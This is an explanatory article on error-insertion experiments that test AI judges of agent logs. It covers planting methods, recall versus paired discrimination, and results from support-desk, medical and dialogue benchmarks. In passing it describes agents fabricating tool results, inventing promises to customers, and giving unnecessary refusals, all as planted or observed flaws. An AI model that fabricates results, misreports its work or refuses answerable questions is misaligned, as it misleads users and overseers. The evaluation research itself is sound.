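# Error-insertion experiments: how transcript length and error position affect what AI judges detect

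## What does an error-insertion experiment measure?

An error-insertion experiment tests a language model acting as a judge. A *judge* reads a record of what another model did and gives a verdict (sound or faulty), a score, or a preference between two records. The experimenters take a record in which nothing went wrong, insert one known error at a chosen place, and count how often the judge notices it. Many researchers call this method fault injection.

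The record, or *transcript*, is usually a dialogue or an agent's log. A dialogue is a series of turns by a user and an assistant. An error in it may be a false claim, or an answer that contradicts what the user said ten turns earlier. An agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like look up information, place orders or edit files. Its log contains the user's request, the model's written reasoning, and each tool call with its result. Logs vary a lot in length. The tool-using transcripts in *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) have 2 to 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6. Agents that operate a desktop computer can take hundreds of steps, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026).

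A judge's instructions can be short. One prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges, contains the task, the transcript and a few guidelines, including one to look for errors, inconsistencies or failures. The judge must explain its reasoning, then answer TRUE if the agent completed the task or FALSE if it did not.

Developers rely on AI judges because human readers are expensive, especially when logs are long. A hand-written program that checks the result is often more reliable, but someone has to write a new one for each task, as Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Judges now score agents on benchmarks, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, lists curating huge synthetic datasets among their other uses. They also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards whatever the judge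 approves. A judge's mistakes affect all these uses. Wrong rewards teach a model the wrong behaviour, and Wang, Gu and colleagues estimate that a judge that misclassifies even 10 to 15% of transcripts can substantially change the ranking of agents.

### A refund in eight steps

The log below is invented. A customer wants to return headphones she has already taken out of the box, and the shop's support agent handles her request.

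| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the customer's account | Identity confirmed |
| 2 | Looks up the order | Headphones, $80.00 paid, delivered nine days ago |
| 3 | Reads the returns policy | Returns within 30 days; 15% restocking fee on opened items |
| 4 | Issues a refund of $68.00 | Payment accepted |
| 5 | Creates a return label | Label sent |
| 6 | Tells the warehouse to expect a parcel | Message received |
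| 7 | Closes the ticket | Ticket closed |
| 8 | Writes to the customer that her refund is on its way | Message sent |

The refund is correct, since 15% of $80 is $12 and that leaves $68. An experimenter then changes the refund in step 4 to $80.00 and leaves the other seven steps unchanged. The payment system accepts this amount too. The $80.00 is the *planted error*, and the original log is its *clean parent*. The experimenter knows the error's type (a wrong amount) and its location. The error's *depth* is its position as a share of the transcript's length, from 0% at the start to 100% at the end, so step 4 of eight is a depth of 50%.

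A judge then reads the altered log. *Detection* means that it reports an error in the log, and *localisation* means that it identifies step 4 as the location. Detection alone doesn't show that the judge found the inserted error. It might have objected to the tone of the message in step 8, and a scorer who looked only at the verdict would credit it with finding the wrong refund.

Experimenters test the judge on many transcripts because a single result proves little. *Recall* is how often the judge flags transcripts that contain an error, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it flags clean ones. Neither figure means much alone, because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. Some experimenters therefore subtract the flag rate on the clean originals from the flag rate on the altered copies, a measure they call paired discrimination.

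In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) ran such an experiment on a simulated support desk much like the one above, with 300 faulty transcripts and 100 clean ones. One of his judges, a 14-billion-parameter model instructed to check each step, flagged 257 of the faulty transcripts (86% recall). In 72% of the 300, it flagged the transcript and also named the exact step containing the error. It flagged none of the clean transcripts, but with only 100 of them, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

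Detection also depends on what the judge gets to read. The final message, in step 8, is the same in both versions of the refund log, so a judge that sees only that message and the customer's request cannot tell the versions apart. Mohammadi therefore records whether each planted error changes the agent's final reply. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) does the same in experiments on medical agents, where the errors include wrong patients, wrong doses and skipped laboratory checks.

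### Why experimenters plant errors

An alternative to inserting errors is to collect transcripts in which agents went wrong on their own and have people mark the errors. Wang, Gu and colleagues did something close to this for agents that operate smartphones. Nine graduate students labelled 931 transcripts, with two to four students per transcript. Any two annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Even with this much work, the labels showed only whether each run succeeded or failed, not the step at which a failed run went wrong.

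Wang, Hu and colleagues took 70% of their transcripts from unaltered agent runs and made the rest by planting errors. Three model judges labelled each transcript, disagreements went to a further review, and humans audited 291 pairs of transcripts. The auditors agreed with each other well, though less so on complex planning tasks than on refusals of unsafe requests. Because the labels come largely from model judges, the test may share those judges' blind spots, and auditing a sample can only reduce that risk.

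Planting the error removes most of this trouble. Mohammadi observes that using human labels tests the labeller along with the judge. In his experiment the label follows from the edit, so each of the 400 transcripts comes with a record of whether it is faulty and, if so, the step, the type of error and the clean parent, all "at no annotation cost". *BabelJudge* (2026) applies the same principle to judges that choose between two transcripts. It degrades a correct reference transcript, so the reference is always the right choice. But if the supposedly clean parent already contains an unnoticed error, a judge's correct report of that error will count as a false alarm. Ghafouri guards against this by accepting an agent's run as a parent only if it passes both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker.

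The experimenter also chooses where to put the error and what kind of error it is. The same wrong refund can go into a log of eight steps or one of eighty, near the beginning or near the end. With natural errors (those that an agent makes unprompted), a longer log may also record a harder task, which makes it difficult to tell whether a judge missed the error because of the log's length or the task's difficulty. Choosing the kind of error helps researchers study errors that are rare but dangerous. In the medical benchmark that Ghafouri used, only three of the 300 original tasks called for a medication order, too few to show how judges handle overdoses. She added 15 more such tasks and multiplied or divided the doses by ten, giving her 18 dose errors to test.

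The drawback of planting errors is that they may not resemble the ones agents really make. A judge could catch nearly every wrong refund that an experimenter writes into a log and still miss the mistakes agents make at a working support desk. Mohammadi notes that his benchmark measures what a judge can catch, not how often each fault occurs in practice.

### Mutation testing and needles in haystacks

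Software engineers have seeded programs with known defects since the 1970s to find out how good their tests are. Richard Lipton proposed the technique, called mutation testing, in a 1971 class paper, and later authors usually cite DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), *Hints on Test Data Selection*, as its source. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, such as a changed arithmetic operator or a deleted statement, and runs the programmer's test cases on every copy. If a copy's output differs from the original program's, the tests have "killed" that mutant. Offutt and Untch, in *Mutation 2000*, define the mutation score as the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that behave differently from the original. In an experiment on judges, the judge takes the place of the test cases and the clean parent takes the place of the original program. Unlike mutation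 testing, the experiment also needs a false-alarm rate, because a judge may well flag the clean parent wrongly, whereas a tester confirms that the original program gives the right output on each test before turning to the mutants. DeMillo and colleagues also argued that simple faults are enough because of what they called the coupling effect, in which tests that uncover simple errors are often also effective against much more complex ones. That claim is about programs and their tests, and it would need separate evidence before anyone relied on it for judges.

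The practice of varying length and depth comes from needle-in-a-haystack tests, which measure how well a model uses a long input. Greg Kamradt published the original version in 2023. *LLM Context Length Testing* reports results for GPT-4 at 15 document lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 15 depths. At each combination, the tester placed a fact in the document and asked the model to retrieve it. GPT-4 retrieved the fact at every depth in short documents, but in long ones it began to fail when the fact was between 10% and 50% of the way down. Later models score almost perfectly, but *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, cautions against drawing strong conclusions from these scores. The test only requires a model to find a known sentence in unrelated text, and Chroma found that models became less reliable on other tasks as the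 input grew.

In *Bug in the Code Stack*, Lee, Sharma and Hu (2024) replaced the hidden fact with an error. They joined short samples of Python code into inputs of 500 to 16,000 tokens, put one syntax bug at one of five depths, and asked 11 models for the line and type of the bug. Accuracy generally fell with length, but the size of the drop varied widely between models. Claude 3 Opus fell from 84% on the shortest inputs to 18% on the longest, while GPT-4o fell only from 82% to 74%. Many models also did worse when the bug was near the middle. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo was five to ten times less accurate at finding bugs than on BABILong, a test in which models retrieve facts scattered through long text. Lee and colleagues conclude that code is harder than prose, but the result may equally show that errors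 are harder to find than facts, since the two tests differ in both ways.

Errors are likely to be harder to find than needles. In a needle test, the model looks for something specific that is always there, whereas a judge of transcripts generally does not know what kind of error to look for or whether there is one. Even the models in the bug test had more help than such a judge, because they knew from the prompt that the code contained a bug and which types were possible.

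An error often cannot be recognized on its own, unlike a hidden fact that answers the question. A refund of $80.00 in step 4 looks ordinary until the judge calculates the correct amount from the price in step 2 and the fee in step 3. Some errors are omissions. Ghafouri made 38 of her faulty transcripts by deleting the laboratory check that should come before an order, so the judge had to notice that the check was missing. Because recognizing an error can depend on other steps, its depth is harder to interpret than that of a hidden fact. If an experimenter moves the wrong refund to step 70 of a long log and leaves the returns policy in step 3, the error is deeper but also much further from the evidence against it.

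Researchers plant errors in transcripts to learn how transcript length and error position affect whether AI judges detect them. They also want to know whether the results hold for natural errors.

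## How is an error planted in a dialogue or an agent log?

An experimenter who plants an error has to make one step wrong, keep the others right, and make the transcript still read as the record of one run. These aims can conflict because later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that had really refunded $80.00 in step 4 of the refund log might have written a different message to the customer in step 8, or noticed the mistake and corrected it. Researchers use five methods, which differ mainly in how they produce the steps after the error.

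### Rewriting one step

In the simplest method, a language model receives a correct log, a step number and a type of error, and rewrites that step to introduce the error. The $80.00 refund in step 4 is an edit of this kind, and the faulty log differs from the original only in that step. REFLECT, another test of judges, also relies on such model-written edits.

The unchanged steps can reveal the error, though. If the message in step 8 had included the amount, the altered log would show a refund of $80.00 but a promise of $68.00, and a judge could flag the mismatch without checking the returns policy. The same problem occurs within a step if the agent's written reasoning still works out $68.00 before a call for $80.00. Early errors are worse because more unchanged steps follow them. If the model makes the agent open another customer's account in step 1, the next seven steps are still about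 the right customer's headphones. The method is therefore safest for errors that no later step refers to.

The rewriting model may also write in a different style from the agent or accidentally add a second mistake. Changing a single value, as Ghafouri did with medication doses, makes both problems less likely.

Comparing two transcripts side by side creates another difficulty. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RankJudge* that if the planted error is the only difference between the two, the judge can look for the difference instead of assessing each transcript as a whole. A judge that reads one transcript at a time cannot do this.

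### Replaying the edited call

After a simple rewrite, the old tool result stays in the log next to the new call. "Payment accepted" is plausible for $80.00. But a refund of $800.00 on an $80.00 order would probably have failed, so a log that shows it as accepted contains a false tool result as well as the agent's error. Experimenters can avoid this by running the edited call in a simulated environment and recording the new result, as Mohammadi does in *trajectory-judge*.

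Getting a real result for the altered call does not make the later steps consistent with it. If the planted error is a wrong order number in step 2, the simulator might return a $35 phone case, but the agent still refunds $68.00 for headphones in step 4 because it made that decision after seeing a different order. The experimenter can also replay the later calls to see which still go through, but the agent's choices remain those of the original run. The real result can also make the error too easy to find. If the payment system rejects the planted $800.00, the log now contains an error message, which a judge can flag without checking the amount.

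Replay only works if the simulator returns the same result for the same call, since otherwise the unedited steps would change too. To check this, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, reran every successful stored call to tools that keep no memory between calls. All 10,396 results were unchanged, apart from the run-time dates in forecasts. Gurram's calendar tool was less predictable because agents running at the same time shared one calendar, so a result could depend on what another agent had just booked. Similarly, if one replay refunds an order at a simulated refund desk, the next might get a different result because the money has already been refunded, unless the experimenter resets the database each time.

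### Generating the whole conversation from a plan

Later steps can agree with the error if a model writes them knowing it is there. For the refund log, the experimenter would write a plan with one entry per step. The entry for step 4 would have the agent overlook the restocking fee, and the other entries would describe correct work. A model would then write all eight steps, so the message in step 8 could promise $80.00. The style would be the same throughout, but the model would have invented the payment system's reply, and there would be no error-free original of the log. The model may also put the error in the wrong step, add a second one, or leave the error out.

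RankJudge uses this method for dialogues about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and company filings. Each test item is a pair of dialogues based on the same document. One dialogue has a single flawed turn (a turn is a user's message and the assistant's reply), and the other should have none. The flaw is one of seven types, some of which were much harder to produce than others.

| Failure type | What the assistant does in the flawed turn | Pairs generated | Pairs that passed all checks | Pairs in the final set |
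|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Quietly contradicts a correct claim from an earlier turn | 132 | 96 | 88 |
| Evasion | Gives peripheral details and avoids the central point | 165 | 126 | 108 |
| Disorganised answer | Buries the correct answer in a muddled reply | 174 | 34 | 30 |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the document does not support | 180 | 156 | 104 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks an instruction that the user gave early on | 147 | 86 | 79 |
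| Missing clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means instead of asking | 231 | 178 | 103 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Claims not to know something that is in the document | 171 | 145 | 140 |
| All | | 1,200 | 821 | 652 |

Tang and colleagues generate the better dialogue separately, so that a judge cannot compare the two line by line. But if only the flawed dialogue contained an unanswerable question, for example, a judge could identify it by its questions. The better dialogue therefore puts its assistant under the same pressure. When the planted flaw is a fabricated answer, both users ask something that the document does not cover. One assistant makes up an answer and the other admits that it doesn't know. Each pair also gets one of seven user styles, such as sceptical, misinformed or prone to jumping between topics. The flawed turn has to match the others in tone and length, and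 the assistant must not announce what it is doing wrong.

GPT-5.5 wrote the dialogues and then checked them, with the plans and the intended labels in front of it. It made three checks:

- **Coherence:** whether the plan makes sense for that document, user and flaw. Of 1,200 pairs, 1,194 passed (99.5%).
- **Adherence:** whether the finished dialogues follow their plans, with the flaw in the named turn and nowhere else. Of the remaining pairs, 1,031 passed (86%).
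- **Grounding:** whether the document supports every factual claim outside the flawed turn. This left 821 pairs (80% of those checked).

Almost a third of the pairs failed at least one check, so a plan alone is poor evidence that the planned error is in the text. Pairs with disorganised answers did worst, with 130 of 174 failing the adherence check. Often the answer that was meant to be disorganised was still clear. When the model disorganised it more thoroughly, it tended to drop or distort a fact, which turned the flaw into a different type.

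Tang and colleagues then tested 21 judges. A judge had to name the better dialogue, the flawed turn in the other one and the type of flaw, and it got credit only if all three were right. The prompt told it that the worse dialogue contained exactly one problematic reply, so the main test gives no false-alarm rate. Scores come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every judge and every pair a strength, θ. The chance that a judge is fully right about a pair is

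θ(judge) / (θ(judge) + θ(pair)).

The researchers convert these strengths to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, GPT-5.5 second with 1867, and gpt-oss-20b last with 762. These ratings imply that, on a pair rated 1500, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a 93% chance of a fully correct answer and gpt-oss-20b about 1%. The median pair with a missing clarification was rated 1525, compared with 849 for fabricated answers and unnecessary refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 came 11th, and none of four rewritten prompts made it as accurate as Sonnet 4.6, which came fifth.

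A looser criterion, which requires the right dialogue and turn but not the right error type, ranked the judges in almost the same order as the strict one (rank correlation 0.968, where 1 means an identical order). Requiring the type mainly widened the gaps between judges. Weak judges tended to label everything evasion, and the worst overused that label by 41.6 percentage points. Requiring the turn also matters, because in one pair about a Monsanto filing, 17 of the 21 judges chose the better dialogue, but four of those 17 picked the wrong turn as the flawed one in the other dialogue.

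Tang and colleagues break their results down by type of flaw, style of user and subject, but not by the position of the flawed turn. A breakdown by position would need care because position and type are linked. For example, an assistant cannot contradict itself or forget an earlier instruction in its first reply. It is also unclear how evenly the flaws are spread over the turns, because the program draws the flawed turn in advance in the published pseudocode, but the published prompt instructs the writing model to choose it.

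The model that writes the dialogues also affects the scores. When Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 generate a smaller set of pairs, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh place and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The other 19 judges kept nearly the same order. This suggests that a model has an advantage in judging dialogues it wrote, and that experimenters should leave it out of the ranking for those dialogues.

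### Interfering with a running agent

An experimenter can also plant the error while the agent is still working. In the refund case, the agent asks the payment system to refund $68.00, but a program intercepts the call and changes the amount to $80.00. The payment system confirms $80.00, and the rest of the log records how the agent actually responds to the wrong refund. It may promise the customer $80.00 in step 8, ask the warehouse to hold the parcel while it sorts out the overpayment, or notice nothing.

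The other version of this method is to tell the agent to fail, for instance by instructing it to ignore restocking fees. Aegis, a project on multi-agent systems, produces errors in a similar way. Because the agent writes the wrong call itself, its reasoning is more likely to match the call. But its errors may be cruder than those an agent makes without being told to fail.

When an experimenter intercepts and alters an agent's call, they must choose which version to include in the judge's transcript. Gurram's logs keep both the version the agent wrote and the one that ran. A judge that sees a request for $68.00 followed by a payment of $80.00 would reasonably blame the payment system. If the transcript contains only the altered call, the judge would blame the agent, although the agent's reasoning may still support $68.00.

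Gurram's April 2026 study measured the effect of changing one argument in an agent's first tool call. A program replaced the value with a wrong one that the tool would still accept, such as Manchester for London, another patient's number, or a date shifted by 180 days. The same model also did each task without the change, which gave 1,085 pairs of runs across seven models, on tasks with simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. A validator program then checked each run's tool calls, their effects and the final answer against the correct ones. The share of wrong runs rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). In the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

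AI judges missed most of this. A panel of three models, deciding by majority, put the increase over all 1,085 pairs at only 2.5 points (−0.2 to 5.6). They had little chance of doing better, because they compared the final answer with a reference text that only described the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and didn't include the correct temperature. The result is therefore weak evidence of how judges perform when they read a full log.

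The experiment also showed several ways that planting an error in a live run can fail. Sometimes no tool call runs, so there is nothing to alter. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, because it wrote its final answer together with its first call and the session ended before the call could run. Its error rate hardly changed, which could be mistaken for robustness.

Agents may also recover. Among the pairs with no failed calls, the models solved 277 tasks in the unaltered run and still solved 91 of them after the alteration. The validator passes a run only if the right call was among those executed, so these agents must have made it at some point. Gurram nevertheless says that agents in this set-up rarely noticed the wrong result and repeated the call correctly. Over all the pairs, 286 runs went from right to wrong, and in 157 of these the agent never made the call with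 the correct value. Recovery makes the label uncertain in a test of judges. If the refund agent reclaims the extra $12 in step 6, the log still contains a wrong refund, but the customer ends up with the right amount. Experimenters need to decide beforehand whether a judge should flag such a log.

Other runs acquired new errors. Of the 286 that went from right to wrong, 27 ended with the agent fabricating a result and 48 were incomplete. A judge that flags the fabrication has found a real error, but not the planted one. The unaltered run is also a weak control because it was wrong in more than half the pairs. Gurram found that even without interference, repeat runs of GPT-4o-mini on the same task got different correctness labels about 15% of the time at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness.

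Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, follow a planted error through systems of several agents, where each agent may reject, revise or adopt what it receives. They run the same system on the same question with and without the error. Another model, which they call the observer, compares the two runs at every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on several scales, including factual error and hallucination. From these scores they fit a matrix M for each agent, so that

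change in output ≈ M × change in input.

A similar matrix describes how earlier messages combine into an agent's input. Chaining the matrices in the order the agents work predicts how strongly the final output responds to the planted error. The predicted ranking of conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one. An experimenter could use such predictions to avoid planting errors where later agents usually remove them. However, the method needs a reliable observer, which is itself an AI judge.

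### Transferring an error from a failed run

*CORRECT* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) copies the mistake from a real failure, whereas in the methods described so far an experimenter or a model decides what it should be. It starts with a large set of successful runs by multi-agent systems and a smaller set of failed runs in which people have marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

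Yu, Li and colleagues match each successful run with the most similar failed run, based on the task and how the agents interact. A model such as GPT-5 reads both and writes a plan that names the step to change, adapts the error to the successful run and considers the effect on later steps. The model that produced the successful run then rewrites the message at that step, to keep the style consistent. It is instructed to write an error that is realistic for that agent and leads to a wrong final answer.

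For the refund log, the closest failure might be a hotel booking in which the agent read the cancellation policy and then refunded the full price without deducting the cancellation fee. In the shop, this becomes the $80.00 refund in step 4, an invented instance of a real kind of mistake. What happens in steps 5 to 8 depends on how the steps after the altered one were produced, which Yu, Li and colleagues do not specify. If they kept the old steps, contradictions can arise, as they do after any rewrite. If the agents continued from the altered message, they could have recovered. In one of their tests, some planted errors left the final answer unchanged, so those errors were not decisive by the researchers' own definition.

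Any mistakes in the human labels also carry over into this method. Yu, Li and colleagues report that the annotators of Who&When, an earlier collection of fewer than 200 failed runs, spent over 30 hours on it and still disagreed more than half the time. If annotators marked the wrong step in a failed run, every successful run matched with it would get the wrong pattern.

The resulting dataset has more than 2,000 transcripts, covering planning, mathematics, science questions and questions that require several documents. To test how realistic the planted errors are, Yu, Li and colleagues gave expert labellers an equal mix of planted and natural errors and asked them which were which. The labellers did no better than guessing, taking 47.1% of the planted errors for natural ones and correctly recognising only 42.3% of the natural ones. However, the paper also reports that all the labellers took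 the same 52.9% of the planted errors for natural ones, which would make the overall rate at least 52.9%, not 47.1%. The reported number of labellers also changes from four to five. The test suggests that people cannot easily pick out the planted errors, but it does not show that a judge would find them as easy or as hard to detect as natural ones.

### Checking the planted error

GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the RankJudge dialogues, so it could have missed its own mistakes. Tang and colleagues examined 120 of the dialogue pairs themselves and found problems in 17 (14%). In some, the flaw fitted more than one type. Others did not match their intended labels, for example because the better dialogue also contained a flaw. Missing clarifications accounted for 11 of the 17.

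It is unclear whether the 14% holds for the other pairs. The main text describes the 120 as a random sample, in which case the rate would be roughly the same across the whole pool. But the appendix describes the annotators reviewing pairs already under suspicion, in which case the overall rate would be lower. The annotators also saw the intended labels and the judges' answers, so they did not assess the pairs independently.

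Most of the problems were in the pairs that judges found hardest. Tang and colleagues supported this by fine-tuning a small model on pairs of different difficulty. Training on the easiest group gave more than twice the score of training on the hardest. They had already dropped 118 pairs on which every judge was right or every judge was wrong. They then removed the 17 problem pairs and the hardest 5% of the rest, leaving 652. This filtering makes sense for ranking judges, and putting the hardest pairs back barely changed their order. It is less suitable for measuring what judges miss, because an error that no judge finds may be a bad label or may be well hidden, and the filtering discards both.

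Human checks can fail even when the checkers agree. In Gurram's study, three annotators labelled 100 runs and were unanimous on 91. The validator could assess 85 of the runs, and its verdict differed from the annotators' majority on 18. Gurram checked these 18 against the correct tool results, and they supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two unclear. The annotators had seen only the vague task descriptions, and in several cases they accepted a plausible answer from an agent that had never used a tool. Automated checks can also fail if their reference is wrong. The benchmark's files listed a correct sequence of calls for each task, but in 360 of 945 tasks that sequence contradicted the user's request. Gurram had to rebuild the correct calls from the users' requests before the validator could distinguish a planted error from a sound step.

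## How can one tell detection from a habit of flagging?

High recall does not show that a judge flags transcripts because of the errors in them. One judge that Mohammadi tested on his simulated support desk flagged 297 of the 300 faulty transcripts, and its recall of 99% was the highest of any judge in the experiment. But it also flagged all 100 clean transcripts, so its verdicts were no help in telling faulty transcripts from clean ones.

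The F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), hardly distinguishes detection from a habit of flagging here. Three quarters of the transcripts in this set are faulty, so a judge that flags everything has a precision of 75% and an F1 of 0.857. This judge scored 0.852. A rule-checking program that never flagged a clean transcript scored only 0.800.

### Comparing each transcript with its clean parent

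Experimenters calculate paired discrimination, written Δ, pair by pair. If J is 1 when the judge flags a transcript and 0 when it doesn't, then over n pairs

Δ = (1/n) × Σ [J(faulty transcript) − J(clean parent)].

A pair adds 1 to the sum if the judge flags only the faulty transcript and subtracts 1 if it flags only the original. If the two verdicts agree, the pair adds nothing. Suppose a judge reads ten altered refund logs and their originals. It flags seven of the altered logs and the originals of six of those seven, but no other originals. Its recall is 70% and its Δ is 0.1.

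The parent has the same customer and writing style as the faulty copy, and almost the same length. Subtracting the judge's verdict on the parent from its verdict on the copy therefore removes the effect of anything in the shared text that leads the judge to flag an error. This includes the effect of length, if the judge raises more false alarms on longer transcripts.

The subtraction can understate detection. If a judge flags a clean log for its tone, it cannot flag the altered copy any more strongly, so it gets no credit for finding the wrong refund. The subtraction can also overstate detection if the judge reacts to traces of editing. Ghafouri checked for this in her medical experiment with 60 harmless edits, such as reordering the fields of a request or adding a zero after the decimal point. These edits barely changed the judges' discrimination.

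### The support-desk experiment

Mohammadi's support-desk agent has seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the returns policy, confirm that the order is eligible, and then either refund the exact amount authorised or escalate the case. Its final reply may claim only what the tool results support. There are six kinds of case: full refunds, refunds with a restocking fee, expired return periods, non-refundable items, orders that belong to someone else, and orders already refunded.

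The clean transcripts come from a fixed script that handles every case correctly. The payment tool will refund an order even if nobody has checked its eligibility. Mohammadi designed it this way because real payment systems do the same, and because an agent could not otherwise skip the check and still complete the refund. He then planted 50 errors of each of six types, four of which leave the final reply unchanged.

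He tested five judges:

- **Rules:** a program with eight fixed rules and no language model.
- **Reply-only:** Qwen2.5 14B, shown the customer's request and the final reply.
- **Step-checking 14B:** the same model, shown the whole transcript and told to check each step against the procedure.
- **Step-checking 8B:** Llama 3.1 8B, with the same transcript and instructions.
- **Majority vote:** three step-checking verdicts from the 14B model, sampled with some randomness.

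| Judge | Recall (300 faulty) | Clean transcripts flagged (of 100) | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 66.7% | 0 | +0.60 |
| Reply-only 14B | 61.3% | 33 | +0.16 |
| Step-checking 14B | 85.7% | 0 | +0.83 |
| Step-checking 8B | 99.0% | 100 | −0.01 |
| Majority vote | 84.3% | 1 | +0.81 |

The paired figures cover 251 of the 300 errors, because the judges had not read the original, error-free transcripts for the other 49. Voting tripled the cost without a measurable gain.

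The results by type show how far recall can mislead. In this table, the first four types leave the reply unchanged.

| Planted error | Reply-only recall | Reply-only Δ | Step-checking 14B recall | Step-checking 14B Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
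| Refunds an unauthorised amount | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops early and sends a holding message | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

For the first four error types, the reply-only judge received the same text for the faulty transcript as for its clean parent, so it could not have detected the errors. It still flagged up to 76% of them, even though its prompt stated that being unable to see the steps was not evidence of failure.

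The judge's flags depended on the kind of case. Among the clean transcripts, it flagged 13 of the 17 full refunds, 10 of the 17 refunds with a restocking fee and 10 of the 16 orders already refunded, but none of the other 50. An unauthorised amount can only occur in a case with a restocking fee, and the judge often flagged those cases even when they were clean. The first two types of error can occur in any case, including the kinds it never flagged when clean, so its recall on them was lower.

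This is why the control has to be the transcript's own parent. The judge's recall on unauthorised refunds was 76%, but it flagged the parents of those transcripts just as often. Subtracting its overall false-alarm rate of 33% instead would leave 43 points that look like detection.

Separating the errors by their consequences doesn't solve the problem either, because the raw flag rates still overstate detection. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the errors that led to a wrong outcome, such as a wrong refund, and 45% of those that did not. After pairing, the figures are +0.39 and +0.05, and both come entirely from the two error types that change the reply.

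In October 2026, Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same prompt and model on a newer version of the serving software. Recall on the four invisible error types fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, while paired discrimination was zero in both runs. From recall alone, a researcher might have concluded that the judge had become much worse at detecting these errors, which it could not see in either run.

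Because the two 14B judges differ in their instructions as well as in what they read, Mohammadi also tested the two missing combinations. Telling the model to check each step did not help when it saw only the reply (Δ = −0.01 on the four invisible types). When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, Δ was +0.69, compared with +1.00 when it was also told to check the steps. Without that instruction, it still caught all 100 refunds that were unauthorised or unchecked, but only 32 of the 50 requests for an invented product and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. So the judge needed to see the steps, and the instruction to check them helped mainly with the less conspicuous errors.

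Even the step-checking 14B judge missed 41 of the 50 invented promises. These used only four different sentences. The judge flagged the promise of a voucher all 8 times, but the other three sentences only once in 42 attempts. In one transcript, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, which appeared nowhere in the log. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and declared the transcript clean with a confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it.

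Both models are small and date from 2024, so the step-checking results may not hold for current judges. The reply-only judge's result doesn't depend on the model, because any judge that receives identical text for the faulty transcript and its parent will have a Δ of zero on average.

### How many flags are correct when errors are rare

Faulty transcripts make up 75% of Mohammadi's test set, but a working agent may go wrong far less often. This changes the precision, even if the judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same:

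precision = (recall × error rate) / (recall × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)).

If 5% of 1,000 transcripts contain an error, 50 are faulty and 950 are clean. The reply-only judge has a recall of 0.613 and a false-alarm rate of 0.33, so it would flag about 31 of the faulty transcripts and 314 of the clean ones. About one in eleven flagged transcripts would contain an error, a precision of about 0.09.

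The step-checking 14B judge flagged no clean transcripts, which would give it a precision of 1. But the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to 3.6%. At that rate, and with its recall of 0.857, it would flag about 43 faulty transcripts and 34 clean ones, for a precision of only about 0.55. The majority vote raised one false alarm in 100, which lowers its estimated precision to 0.82.

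The same formula shows how many clean transcripts a test needs. With this recall and error rate, 90% precision requires a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5%. For the top of the confidence interval to be that low, the judge would have to read about 735 clean transcripts without a false alarm.

Ghafouri made the same calculation for the strongest of her six judges. She found that 63% of that judge's flags would be correct if 5% of transcripts contained an error, and 25% if only 1% did.

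### Controls that look clean, and errors with a giveaway

A false-alarm rate is only as accurate as the labels on the clean transcripts. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, show how misleading the rate can be when those labels are wrong, although they tested judges on single answers, not transcripts. They changed one fact in a set of source passages and had three models answer a question from the altered text. The same models then judged the answers against the original passages. An answer counted as faulty if it repeated the altered fact, and any flag on an answer that did not counted as a false alarm.

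Human reviewers checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no real false alarms among them. In most cases, the judge had found a different, real error, and the rest were labelling mistakes or unclear cases. The reviewers had picked the cases to learn what caused such flags, so the sample does not show how common each cause is. Still, the result supports checking every clean parent before using it, as Ghafouri did with her two checkers. Selvam and Ghosh had no clean parents, because a model wrote each answer afresh and could make other mistakes in it.

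*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) addresses another weak point of paired discrimination. Its test, also on single answers, concerns citations of internet standards that a later document has replaced. The obvious control is an answer that cites the newer document. With that control, a judge that objects to every old citation would get a perfect Δ, because it would flag the faulty answer and pass the control without checking whether the old standard was still in force on the date in question.

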